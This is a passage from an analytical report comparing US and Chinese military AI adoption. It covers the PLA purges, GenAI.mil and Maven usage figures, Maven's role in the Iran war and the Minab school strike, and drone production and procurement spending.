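The same split may apply to AI. CSET's count of AI-related contract awards rose from 2023 to 2024, while the purge was spreading, and PLA offices were still requesting specific language models in July 2026. A laboratory can probably buy a small prototype without help from senior leaders. But a command system that joins several services needs someone senior to decide what it should do and make the services share their data. That work would naturally fall to the Joint Staff Department, which has lost its chief and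 four deputies.

The purges have also been uneven. All four past commanders of the Rocket Force have been purged, partly because of an investigation into corrupt procurement. The leaders of the Cyberspace Force, which buys its own AI, had not been purged as of February.

Vacancies could slow the larger programs. In February, outsiders could identify permanent holders for only 11 of 52 key posts, and acting officers held another 23. An acting commander has little reason to start a five-year program that his successor may cancel. China has since appointed new theater commanders, but The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported in September that key posts were still vacant.

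Fear may matter as much as vacancies. Jones and colleagues describe a PLA in which one mistake can end a career, and think the purges have left weaker commanders who show less initiative and depend more on decisions from the center. Such an officer might not volunteer his unit for a trial that could fail. He might also follow the software's advice too readily, because he could blame an approved system if the decision went wrong. Either habit would hurt adoption, since units learn what AI is good for by trying it and reporting honestly when it fails.

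The Party's account is more favorable. The *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) declares that the leadership has removed "serious dangers" hidden in the Party, the state and the military. For procurement, the argument would be that corrupt officers gave contracts to suppliers who bribed them, and that honest replacements will buy better products and open contracts to new companies. This is plausible, especially for the Rocket Force.

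Earlier purges did not end corruption or faked training. In his first five years, Xi purged two former vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission and two sitting members. Zhang Jianhua took bribes from 2008 to 2025, throughout that first campaign and about two years of the second. When the PLA Daily published its editorial on peace disease, inspectors were trying to stop units from faking their training data. The CSIS researchers still found falsified training eight years later. An essay in China Leadership Monitor argues that the purges show Xi can remove powerful generals but could not make the bureaucracy follow his earlier orders to be more professional.

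The accusations against Zhang Youxia and Liu concerned loyalty as well as money. The PLA Daily said they had "seriously trampled on" Xi's authority. If their replacements are chosen mainly for loyalty, there is no particular reason to expect them to be better at technology. In November the PLA sent teams around the theater commands and services to lecture on Party self-governance, reaching more than 101,000 people directly, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026). The lectures took little of anyone's time, but they suggest that the leadership's attention is on Party discipline.

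The purges have probably slowed systems that need several services to cooperate but done little to slow small AI purchases. The obstacle they removed seems to have been mostly bribery, and it is too early to know whether less bribery will lead to better software. Thomas Shugart, in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (2026), warns against making too much of the PLA's troubles. China has spent years converting ferries to launch amphibious vehicles, hardening dozens of air bases and rapidly expanding its missile forces. The missile expansion happened in the branch with the worst procurement scandal, so corruption evidently did not stop the PLA from carrying out a large program. But missiles are easier to count than working software, so a corrupt supplier may find it easier to hide bad code.

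### What Chinese experts say is in the way

Chinese defense specialists have themselves written about obstacles to military AI. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed barriers to developing or fielding it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the arms industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. Most of these specialists thought the United States was ahead in military AI.

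| Obstacle | What the experts wrote | What has changed since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The navy keeps some records only on paper, services share data poorly, and exercises are milder than war | Language models come already trained on public text, but the PLA has no new combat data |
| Networks | Links are too slow or fragile to carry video from many drones, and intruders could corrupt data | In 2024 the PLA created a separate Information Support Force |
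| Sensors | Chinese sensors trail the best foreign ones and have trouble telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters | Tighter US controls make the best chips for processing sensor data harder to get |
| Testing | Tests are expensive, common standards are missing, and nobody can try every situation | PLA researchers have published warnings about DeepSeek's tactical advice |
| Trust | Users cannot tell why a system recommends something or predict how it will behave | Language models can explain themselves in words, but their explanations may be wrong |

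The experts worried particularly about the shortage of combat data. Some suggested ways around it, such as simulations, methods that learn from few examples, and partnerships with commercial firms that process data. Others doubted that any amount of data could give a weapon the equivalent of combat experience.

Bresnick warns that many of the authors he read may not know about the PLA's latest work, and that those who do could not write about it. Because criticizing the PLA openly can hurt an author's career, he counted recommendations as signs of weakness. If an article called for better sensors, he inferred that its author thought existing sensors were not good enough. This is a reasonable way to read censored writing, but an author who recommends more research on sensors may just want funding for it.

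The articles also predate the Chinese language models that the PLA now requests. Those models have removed much of the data problem for translation, document search and drafting, because their developers have already done most of the training. They help little with recognizing ships or guiding drones, so the remaining obstacles are mostly in the uses closest to combat.

In April 2026, Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University told C4ISRNET that the PLA lacks the volume of operational data the US military has built up over decades. She also saw an unresolved tension between the PLA's centralized command culture and the decentralized decisions that AI-enabled operations require. Her assessment is one of the few that directly connect the PLA's command habits to its use of AI.

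Bresnick found that the US military has many of the same problems, including untrustworthy systems, poorly managed data and vulnerable networks. He thought sensors, standards, testing and collecting military data might be particularly difficult for the PLA. His study doesn't compare the two countries systematically, so it is better evidence of what Chinese specialists worry about than of how far behind the PLA is.

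### Models that must follow the Party

Bresnick told C4ISRNET that the Chinese government fears the information that AI could use or generate, because it "could go against Xi Jinping and Communist Party ideals." China requires public chatbots to respect the Party's values, and developers build many of the restrictions into the models, so a PLA unit that downloads a model also gets those restrictions.

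The restrictions should make no difference to software that recognizes ships or predicts engine failures, and little to a program that formats reports. They could harm political and strategic analysis. For example, if a planner asked how people in Taiwan would react to a blockade, a model trained to assume that most of them want unification might underestimate their resistance. The PLA has already requested AI software for similar tasks, such as forecasting how events will develop.

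The PLA can get around much of this. It can retrain a downloaded model on its own material, and Recorded Future thinks it very likely uses American models for some intelligence work. But somebody has to approve a model that will generate criticism of the leadership's assumptions, and few officers would want to do that during a purge.

Retraining on military documents could also introduce a different bias. PLA officers have reasons to flatter their superiors and leave out bad news, and a model trained on their reports will learn to do the same, even if nobody censors it. American officers write flattering reports too, but journalists, auditors and Congress can contradict them in public.

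It is hard to know how much Party control slows adoption, but Party control has not stopped PLA offices from asking for DeepSeek and Qwen. I expect it to matter least for the tools that are easiest to field and most for advice to senior commanders, where the Party also has the most to lose from a wrong answer.

### American experience

Combat provides a military with examples whose outcomes are known. After a strike, analysts can compare what the software identified at a location with what cameras and later satellite images showed, and use the errors to improve it. The war with Iran has added thousands of such cases for Maven. Officers have also learned from the war where the software helps, which they could not have learned as well from a demonstration.

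This advantage would be smaller in a war with China. The US military has mostly fought insurgents and weaker states such as Iraq and Iran, and the CSIS researchers count its lack of recent experience against a major power among its drawbacks. A system that has learned to find launchers in a desert may do badly at finding warships among merchant vessels, under jamming and against an enemy trying to fool it. Some of the Chinese experts also point out that confusion and deception make battle data hard to label correctly. American data is still much better than data from a scripted exercise, and the US military has more practice in turning it into changes that reach units.

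Technical staff are a weaker point for the Pentagon, and the losses that GAO found in the acquisition workforce make it worse. Acquisition staff write the contracts and run the tests needed before an AI engineer's work can reach a unit. The Pentagon can hire companies to do the engineering, but it still needs its own people to judge whether a product works. As they leave, it has to rely more on the seller's claims.

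The PLA has its own technical experts, many of them in its academies. In Bresnick's study of Chinese articles, the most common author affiliation was the National University of Defense Technology. Experts in academies can help the PLA run many experiments, but ordinary brigades also need people who can keep a system running and notice when it goes wrong. Some of the articles raised workforce problems, which the study did not analyze. If the PLA has drawn its engineers from a smaller pool, as Ding's university counts suggest, the shortage would probably show in its field units.

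Steckler and Horowitz both give reason to expect resistance to AI inside the American services, but it is harder to measure than staffing. Maven's success suggests that officers accept AI readily when it speeds up work they already do. They may be less willing when it threatens their careers or budgets. American ships and aircraft are decades old, and their replacements are late and over budget, so every service has large hardware budgets to protect when deciding how much to spend on software.

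### Fewer habits to unlearn

A military that has not fought recently might adopt AI faster because it has fewer proven methods to give up. American officers gained their experience in wars where they usually controlled the air and could rely on their communications. Success in Iran may have reinforced their habits, even though they probably could not count on either advantage in a war with China. The PLA has no recent victories that would make it reluctant to change, and it has already reorganized itself several times under Xi.

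The PLA can also learn from other countries' wars. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) describes how the PLA studies the Russia-Ukraine drone war and uses its analysts' findings to change its training, purchases, equipment and forces. This is good evidence that a military can learn a lot about a new technology without fighting.

The history of the aircraft carrier also supports the argument, since the US Navy overtook Britain's through peacetime war games and exercises. But those exercises worked because officers could be wrong in them. The PLA's critics say its exercises are often scripted and its scores sometimes false. Officers also learn habits from such exercises, like waiting for orders from headquarters and avoiding anything that might go wrong. These habits may be harder to unlearn than a successful tactic because nobody in the PLA has seen them fail in a war.

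The argument is stronger for equipment than for command. A new drone brigade can copy tactics from Ukraine without first undoing existing practices, but to act on software's advice within minutes, a headquarters has to change how the commander, the commissar and the staff above them share decisions. The purges have probably made that change harder.

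## Language models and decision-support systems in use

The US military has two AI systems with very many users, the GenAI.mil portal and the Maven Smart System. Officials release user counts for both, and reporters have covered Maven's role in the war with Iran at length. Public evidence of Chinese military use consists mostly of single cases, such as a military hospital or a frigate.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

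The Pentagon pushed its GenAI.mil portal hard when it opened in December 2025. Posters went up around the building, and Hegseth emailed staff that he wanted everyone to use it, according to a Department of Defense article. A week later, DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reported mixed reactions and many questions from users.

The portal's cumulative number of users passed one million within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. A research official put that total at more than 1.2 million in April (DefenseScoop, 2026), and the Department of Defense put it at over 1.6 million in June.

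Mazol's September 22 total of 1.7 million GenAI.mil users was probably out of date. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported almost the same number on July 2. The total had been growing by about 50,000 a week in the spring, and at that pace it would have reached about 2.3 million by late September.

That makes the other September figure, more than two million users in a single week, easier to believe. But it would still mean that nearly nine in ten people who had ever tried the portal used it that week, a high share for any office software. The portal had added ChatGPT and Grok three weeks earlier, which may have brought people back. The officials may also be counting different groups. Contractors can use the portal, and Emil Michael, the undersecretary who oversees the Pentagon's AI office, cites 3.5 million potential users, while Mazol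 cites three million. In June the department also moved an older application called GAMECHANGER onto the portal, which would make that application's users portal users.

Michael caused separate confusion in June by saying that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day," according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Some coverage, including Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026), then described them as daily users. But 1.5 million fits the cumulative user count for that month, and the portal's traffic was far too low for that many daily users. The department reported "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. Even 100 million prompts would average only about 60 for each of the 1.6 million people who had used the portal, or two or three a week. Mazol's figure of half a million near-daily users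 is more plausible.

Officials also disagree about the starting point. Mazol's figure of 80,000 users is for January 2025, when the administration took office, while Michael gave the same number for December 2025. If Michael is right, the number of users grew almost twentyfold in six months, but if Mazol is right, outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came before the portal opened.

Access seems to explain most of the jump in use. Staff had previously relied on what Mazol called "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Michael said the rules had been unclear and many people already used chatbots at home. If access was the main reason, the PLA could see a similar jump by approving one chatbot for everybody, since Chinese officers also know these tools from civilian life.

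Michael's examples of how people use the portal are ordinary office tasks, such as drafting a job description or turning a stack of papers into a first draft of an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. He said he was describing "the average employee" and not troops in Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. By June, about 50,000 people had signed up for training, roughly one for every thirty users, and there was a waiting list. Staff had also built more than 100,000 agents, which are assistants set up for particular tasks, but nobody has published how many are still in use.

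GenAI.mil is deployed in every service, and perhaps a sixth of the force uses it in daily work. There is no good evidence yet that offices have reorganized around it.

### From Project Maven to 100,000 users

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to have software detect, tag and track objects in the enormous amount of video that its drones and satellites collect (DefenseScoop, 2026). According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The Maven Smart System is the program that staff officers see on their screens, while Project Maven still includes other work, such as training the models that recognize targets.

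That program puts data from many sources on one map, and Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. When a computer-vision model detects a possible target in a video feed, a yellow box appears around it. An officer can check the label, select the target, and see which aircraft or missiles could hit it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can then order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving information between them by hand.

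Maven later added language models, which let an officer ask questions in ordinary English, search uploaded documents, and look for patterns across thousands of detections over time. Until the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Maven depended on Claude for these functions because Anthropic was the first leading AI company whose models ran on classified networks.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Mazol connected the latest doubling with the war. The war may have kept demand high, but it doesn't seem to have sped up Maven's spread. Palantir says the number of users had already been doubling every six months for more than two years, and the growth from May to January matches that rate. At that pace, 50,000 users in January would have become about 125,000 by September.

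Training courses for Maven have to catch up because the software is "being fielded so fast," according to an Army official responsible for teaching it, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (2026). The command trained instructors from February 23 to 27, and the war began the next day. It plans an eight-hour course for operators.

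The Marine Corps has since told its units to give Maven accounts to authorized personnel at every level of command starting October 1, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). It will separately publish an updated plan for using the system. The accounts are evidence that the system is being fielded, but new users' units may not depend on it for some time.

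Maven's funding has also become more secure. Feinberg wrote in his March memo that making Maven a program of record would provide "stable funding," according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. In August, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury had taken charge of the program.

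Maven took nine years to go from a project for labeling drone video to a permanent program in every combatant command. Most of that time went into connecting data and winning over staffs. This is a reason not to expect any military, including the PLA, to turn a new language model into a working command system within a year or two.

### What Maven did in the Iran war

According to CSIS, Maven helped the US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, about ten times what was possible before the system existed. Based on Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, the pace then fell to an average of about 320 a day.

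The first day was unusual because planners had prepared for it. The United States has spent decades compiling lists of fixed sites in Iran, such as bases and headquarters (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Semafor). Intelligence staff choose these "deliberate" targets long in advance, and military lawyers review them. The figure of 1,000 therefore probably reflects how quickly staffs could match weapons to a list more than how quickly AI could find new targets.

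Officials' accounts of AI's role in choosing targets are hard to reconcile. Michael said in June that people develop the target lists "independent of AI," and that AI helps decide when to strike, given the weather and the location of friendly forces. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials had earlier said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Decoder reported that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

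All of these accounts could be partly true if people built the list and Maven ranked what was on it. An officer who receives a ranked list may feel that she chose the targets, while an engineer may feel that the software suggested them. But Michael spoke after months of controversy, and he had a reason to downplay AI's role.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon figures from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. By most accounts the system has improved a great deal since then, but the Pentagon has not published newer figures that would show how much.

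Secrecy is a problem on the American side as well. Bateman and Manson (2026) note in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast about Manson's book on Maven, that key details of how the United States used AI in Iran remain largely hidden.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. Most of the dead were children. Within two weeks, The Intercept reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

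The government has not formally accepted that finding. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In October, Pentagon leaders planned to withhold the full report until after the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). They had not released it by November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026).

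According to most accounts, outdated information was the root cause of the error. US intelligence had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become a school. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in public business listings. An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report.

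The Pentagon's target-development software also contained alerts that the intelligence was old and needed checking, but officials bypassed them for "expediency," three sources told CNN. The New Arab relayed CNN's report in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (July 2026).

How much AI contributed is in dispute. Albergotti's sources, mainly former military officials, blamed people rather than AI, and their account suggests that more use of AI might have saved the school. They thought the compound had probably been on the old target list, and that reviewers should have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. A reviewer who noticed something odd would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

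Later reporting gave AI a larger role in the strike. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the internal review had listed outdated intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan (2026) summarizes the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that goes well beyond those findings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

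The reports conflict less than they seem to. Maven could have recommended the school because it was on a list that people had made and failed to update. In that case, the software passed on a human mistake, and the speed of the operation made it less likely that anyone would catch it. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 85 seconds. David Petraeus, the retired general in the EconoTimes headline, may well be right that a person made the final decision, but that was a weak safeguard if the person had almost no time or reason to question the software's recommendation.

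The public record doesn't show whether the site came from the old list or a new detection, whether any model examined recent images of it, or what the person who approved the strike saw. Those facts would settle whether the software was at fault. GZERO Media fairly noted that AI now attracts blame when things go wrong "even when there isn't evidence that it was used," but the software can't be ruled out while the inquiry remains unpublished.

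The US military kept adopting AI after the strike. Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), and Maven gained tens of thousands of users in the months that followed. Steckler worried that a serious failure would make officers distrust AI, but there is no sign of that so far in the number of users. Many officers may have concluded, as Albergotti's sources did, that the failure was human.

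### What the counts show about benefit

Half a million people who use a chatbot nearly every day must find it useful for something, since ignoring it would be easier. But time saved on writing job descriptions increases fighting power only if people spend it on more important work, and nobody has measured whether they do.

A target count measures one step in a long process. If Maven lets a force choose targets ten times faster, the force will run into another limit, such as its supply of missiles or number of aircraft. Stanley himself asked whether American supply chains could sustain the pace of the Iran campaign for 90, 120 or 180 days. In a long war against China, a force that chose targets ten times faster could run out of its best weapons sooner.

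Stanley's total of 13,000 also does not show whether the targets were worth hitting, and it includes Minab if it covers every strike from the first day. A better measure would compare similar operations with and without the software.

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study of the corps, attributes much of Maven's success to officers and software companies repeatedly revising it together.

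This is stronger evidence of benefit than a user count because it compares the same job done with very different numbers of people. However, it compares an exercise with a war. The 2003 cell worked under fire with the computers and communications of the time, and some of the saving would have come from twenty years of ordinary improvements. But even if the true saving were a tenth of what the comparison suggests, one person would do the work of ten.

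Maven has also not yet produced the connected force the Pentagon wants. In April 2025, GAO found that the department had no framework to guide CJADC2, its plan to link sensors and weapons across the services, and was not tracking progress toward concrete goals. The services were duplicating work and knew too little about what the others had learned from experiments. Maven's growth since then may have helped. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley's claim that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

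### Chinese software in use

The clearest case of the PLA using a language model is in medicine. The South China Morning Post reported in March 2025 that the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theater Command had announced installing a version of DeepSeek's R1 model to suggest treatment plans to doctors. A working system counts as fielded once ordinary staff use it, and the hospital reached that point within weeks of R1's release. If that speed were typical, the PLA's fielding delay would be about a month.

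The use of DeepSeek in PLA hospitals probably isn't typical of AI adoption across the Chinese military. Civilian hospitals all over China were installing DeepSeek at the same time, so the PLA's doctors could copy them. A hospital doesn't need to connect the model to radars or secret networks, and a doctor reviews its suggestions. The announcement gives no indication of how many doctors used it. The PLA's July 2026 request for DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records suggests that military medicine still wanted these tools a year and a half later, and that at least one office did not yet have what it needed.

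Simulation is the other area with specific claims. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take a conventional planning team 48 hours, according to Reuters. This university experiment measured speed, which does not show that the system assessed the most important scenarios correctly. PLA officers have also run battlefield simulations, according to CSET researchers, but published accounts do not give the number who do so regularly, so it is unclear whether this use is routine.

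The best evidence on command aids from official Chinese media concerns one ship, the frigate Qinzhou, and an algorithm meant to cover blind spots in its air defenses. Because this is a real system for a named ship, it has reached at least the purchase stage and may have reached fielding, but it is little evidence about the rest of the fleet. Bresnick's CEPA commentary on the PLA is cautious for the same reason. He writes that China is "exploring" AI for missile guidance, target detection, electronic warfare and decisions, and is developing predictive maintenance. He expects AI to add to the PLA's existing approach to warfare for now rather than replace it.

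The table gives the furthest stage that public evidence supports for each system.

| Software | Furthest stage | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Routine use by about a sixth of personnel | An official's impression, with conflicting totals |
| Maven | Routine use in war, and some change in how staffs work | Officials' own accounts, and no public data on errors |
| DeepSeek at a PLA hospital | Fielding at one site | An announcement with no usage figures |
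| Chinese battlefield simulations | Experiment, perhaps routine use by some officers | Developers' claims about speed |
| Qinzhou's air-defense algorithm | Purchase, perhaps fielding on one ship | A single report in official media |
| DeepSeek tools for PLA offices and commands | Purchase, with some pilots | Requests for bids, and a survey from 2025 |

### Whether silence means slowness

The United States is ahead in documented use of both office assistants and decision support. The gap is larger for decision support, where nothing public on the Chinese side comes close to Maven. Part of that gap was unavoidable because the PLA, which has not fought a war since these systems appeared, could not have a record of wartime use however good its software was. Comparing PLA exercises with Scarlet Dragon would be fairer, but the PLA does not publish results in a form that allows this.

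The US military uses these systems more widely than the PLA. It is harder to say which is adopting them faster, because that requires evidence from at least two dates for each side. Several dates are available for Maven and GenAI.mil. For the PLA, the evidence is one hospital that adopted the technology very quickly and a set of requests that may or may not have led to systems in use.

The silence should count more heavily against the PLA if outsiders would probably have noticed rapid adoption. An analyst might start with even odds that most PLA staff officers have an approved chatbot. A rollout that large should leave traces, such as large server purchases, training courses and enthusiastic articles in the military press. If she thinks there would be a 70 percent chance of seeing clear signs by now, seeing none should lower her estimate from 50 percent to about 23 percent. For a secret targeting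 system, she might expect only a 20 percent chance of clear signs, so the same silence would lower a 50 percent estimate only to about 44 percent. These percentages are only illustrations, but the silence is fair evidence against a mass rollout of chatbots and very weak evidence about command software.

Maven's history supports the second point. It had more than 20,000 users in 2025, yet most people outside the government and its contractors did not know how it worked. Outsiders learned about it because Google employees protested, auditors published reports, Congress received budget documents, and former officials talked to Manson for her book. China has few such sources of information. A Chinese system with 20,000 users could exist today without appearing in any source available to foreign analysts.

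Chinese specialists see data-sharing problems in the PLA like those Maven took years to overcome, and the purges have probably made the PLA's problems harder to solve. This gives some reason to expect the PLA to adopt command software slowly, and it is a better reason than the lack of Chinese user counts.

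## Drones and other uncrewed systems

China has its best chance of adopting military AI faster than the United States in drones, where cheap hardware in large numbers matters more than a frontier model. Chinese companies make most of the world's small civilian drones and many of the parts in other countries' military drones. The US military began buying small attack drones by the tens of thousands only in 2026. But outsiders know little about which drones PLA units fly or how much those drones can do without a pilot.

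### What AI does in a drone

The pilot of a typical small attack drone, called a first-person-view (FPV) drone, steers it by watching live video from its camera. The weak point is the radio link, which jamming can cut, as can a hill or a line of trees when the drone drops toward its target. Some armies avoid this by controlling the drone through a fiber-optic cable that unspools behind it, which requires no AI.

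AI can take over parts of the pilot's job when the link between pilot and drone fails. A drone that has lost satellite navigation can match its camera images against stored pictures of the area, or estimate the distance it has flown from how the ground moves beneath it. Either method involves comparing a few small images a second, which a cheap chip can do.

Recognizing a target takes more computing, but still not much. YOLOv8 nano, a widely used small program for finding objects in pictures, has about three million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions or more. It needs roughly 9 billion calculations per picture, or about 260 billion a second for video at 30 frames a second. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a computer smaller than a credit card, is rated at 40 trillion a second and uses 15 watts or less. Real programs never reach a chip's rated speed, but this one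 needs less than 1 percent of it.

The software often needs to work only briefly. A program manager told senators that some companies that competed for Pentagon orders in early 2026 used automatic target recognition for the last 100 meters. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers that distance in less than four seconds.

Drones in a swarm share their positions and divide up the work. A simple rule, such as "take the nearest target that no other drone has claimed," needs almost no computing even with hundreds of drones. It is harder to keep the drones in contact under jamming and to make sure they behave sensibly when some have crashed and others have out-of-date information.

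None of these tasks requires the kind of chip that the United States tries to keep from China, so the American lead in models and computing capacity gives the Pentagon little direct advantage in small drones.

### Factories and parts

Chinese companies hold more than 90 percent of the world market for small non-military drones, according to Senator Roger Wicker, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). He blamed state subsidies and predatory pricing for driving American makers out of the market, and said American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones.

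Owen West, the Pentagon's senior adviser on small drones, said the US military had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for a type of small drone that costs its adversaries about $500. Travis Metz, who manages the Pentagon's main program for buying small drones, said the program would pay $5,000 per drone in its first round and hoped to get the price below $2,000.

The war in Ukraine shows how many drones China's parts industry can support. Metz estimated that Ukraine built about 4.4 million small drones in 2025 and would build some 6 million in 2026, mostly from Chinese components. Russia also builds millions of drones from Chinese parts, according to Roblin's *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). If Chinese factories can supply both sides, they could presumably supply the PLA on a similar scale. The PLA would still have to order the drones,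 train pilots and acquire radios that work under jamming.

American law bars the military from using Chinese versions of about seven critical drone components, because Beijing could cut off the supply or tamper with the parts. West said many of the smaller parts inside those components still come from China. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said only one company on the American market makes drone propulsion motors. The company is in her state, New Hampshire, and Metz conceded it could not yet produce them at scale.

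### Who spends more on equipment

The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defense consultancy, estimated in December 2026 that the PLA spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. The group shared its report exclusively with CBS News, which published the figures in *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). According to the report, China's spending passed the Pentagon's in 2022, by about $3 billion, and the gap has grown since.

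China does not publish comparable figures, so the group estimated what it would cost the United States to buy systems like China's. Jackie Deal, the group's founder, defended this method against the charge of exaggeration, according to ChinaTechNews' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). The method has an advantage over converting yuan into dollars, which can understate how much equipment China gets because Chinese labor and materials are cheaper.

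But the method overstates China's spending wherever American prices are unusually high, and drones are the extreme case. If the PLA bought 100,000 small drones at $500 each, it would spend $50 million. At the Pentagon's first-round price of $5,000, the method would count them as $500 million. The result is closer to a measure of how much equipment each side acquired than of how much it spent, and it depends on what outsiders know about the PLA's purchases and their quality.

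A $6 billion lead is also much smaller than the uncertainty about Chinese spending. CSIS's *China's Military in 10 Charts* gives two estimates of China's total defense spending, $318 billion for 2024 and $471 billion from another study, a difference of $153 billion. The only critic named in the coverage, Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, warned in 2022 that analysts inflate the Chinese threat, so he was not responding to this report.

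The report also came out while Congress was debating President Trump's request for $1.5 trillion in military spending. Trump defended the request by claiming that China spends more than $4 trillion. That is about twelve times the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of $336 billion for 2025. The institute estimates that the United States spent $954 billion that year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement*.

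The broad finding is still believable. The Pentagon spends most of its money on running and maintaining its existing forces, while China spends a larger share on new weapons. A military that buys a lot of new equipment has more chances to put AI into it. But the estimate combines ships, aircraft and missiles, so it doesn't show how much either side spent on drones, let alone autonomous ones.

### What the Pentagon promised and received

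In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset the PLA's larger numbers. By the August 2025 deadline the Pentagon seems to have fielded only hundreds, according to The Washington Times (2025), which cited the Congressional Research Service. The exact number is secret. T.S. Allen, who had directed the drone part of Replicator, also said hundreds had been delivered, but he added that thousands more were on contract and called the program "sort of, mission accomplished" (Aviation Today, 2025).

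Some people involved told The Washington Times that the purchasing system could not get from a contract to a fielded drone in two years. Others blamed the Pentagon for choosing new companies that had only prototypes, and one former official said the incoming Trump administration had treated Replicator as a low priority because it was Biden's.

The Pentagon also had a software problem that more factories would not have fixed. It struggled to find a program that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Responsible Statecraft.

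The Pentagon now has two main efforts for uncrewed systems. The Drone Dominance Program buys small one-way attack drones through a series of contests, called Gauntlets, in which soldiers and Marines fly and score the drones. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, took over Replicator and works on larger attack drones and uncrewed boats.

| Effort | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Thousands of systems by August 2025 | Hundreds by the deadline, thousands more on contract |
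| Drone Dominance, first contest | 22,320 drones within 4.5 months | 13,440 delivered after more than five months |
| Drone Dominance, second contest | About 60,000 drones | Winners announced in September 2026 |
| Drone Dominance, whole program | More than 200,000 drones by 2027 | Two further main contests still to come |

The figures for the first contest come from the program's own tracking site, as Roblin reported in late August. Officials had spoken of about 30,000 drones, and it isn't clear why the site listed fewer. Only three of the eleven companies had finished their deliveries. Roblin thinks a shortage of non-Chinese motors, batteries, sensors and chips is the likely cause of the late deliveries. One of the three had delivered 2,000 drones that were still awaiting inspection, so the military had formally accepted at most about 11,400. Metz estimates that Ukraine builds more small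 drones than that in a day.

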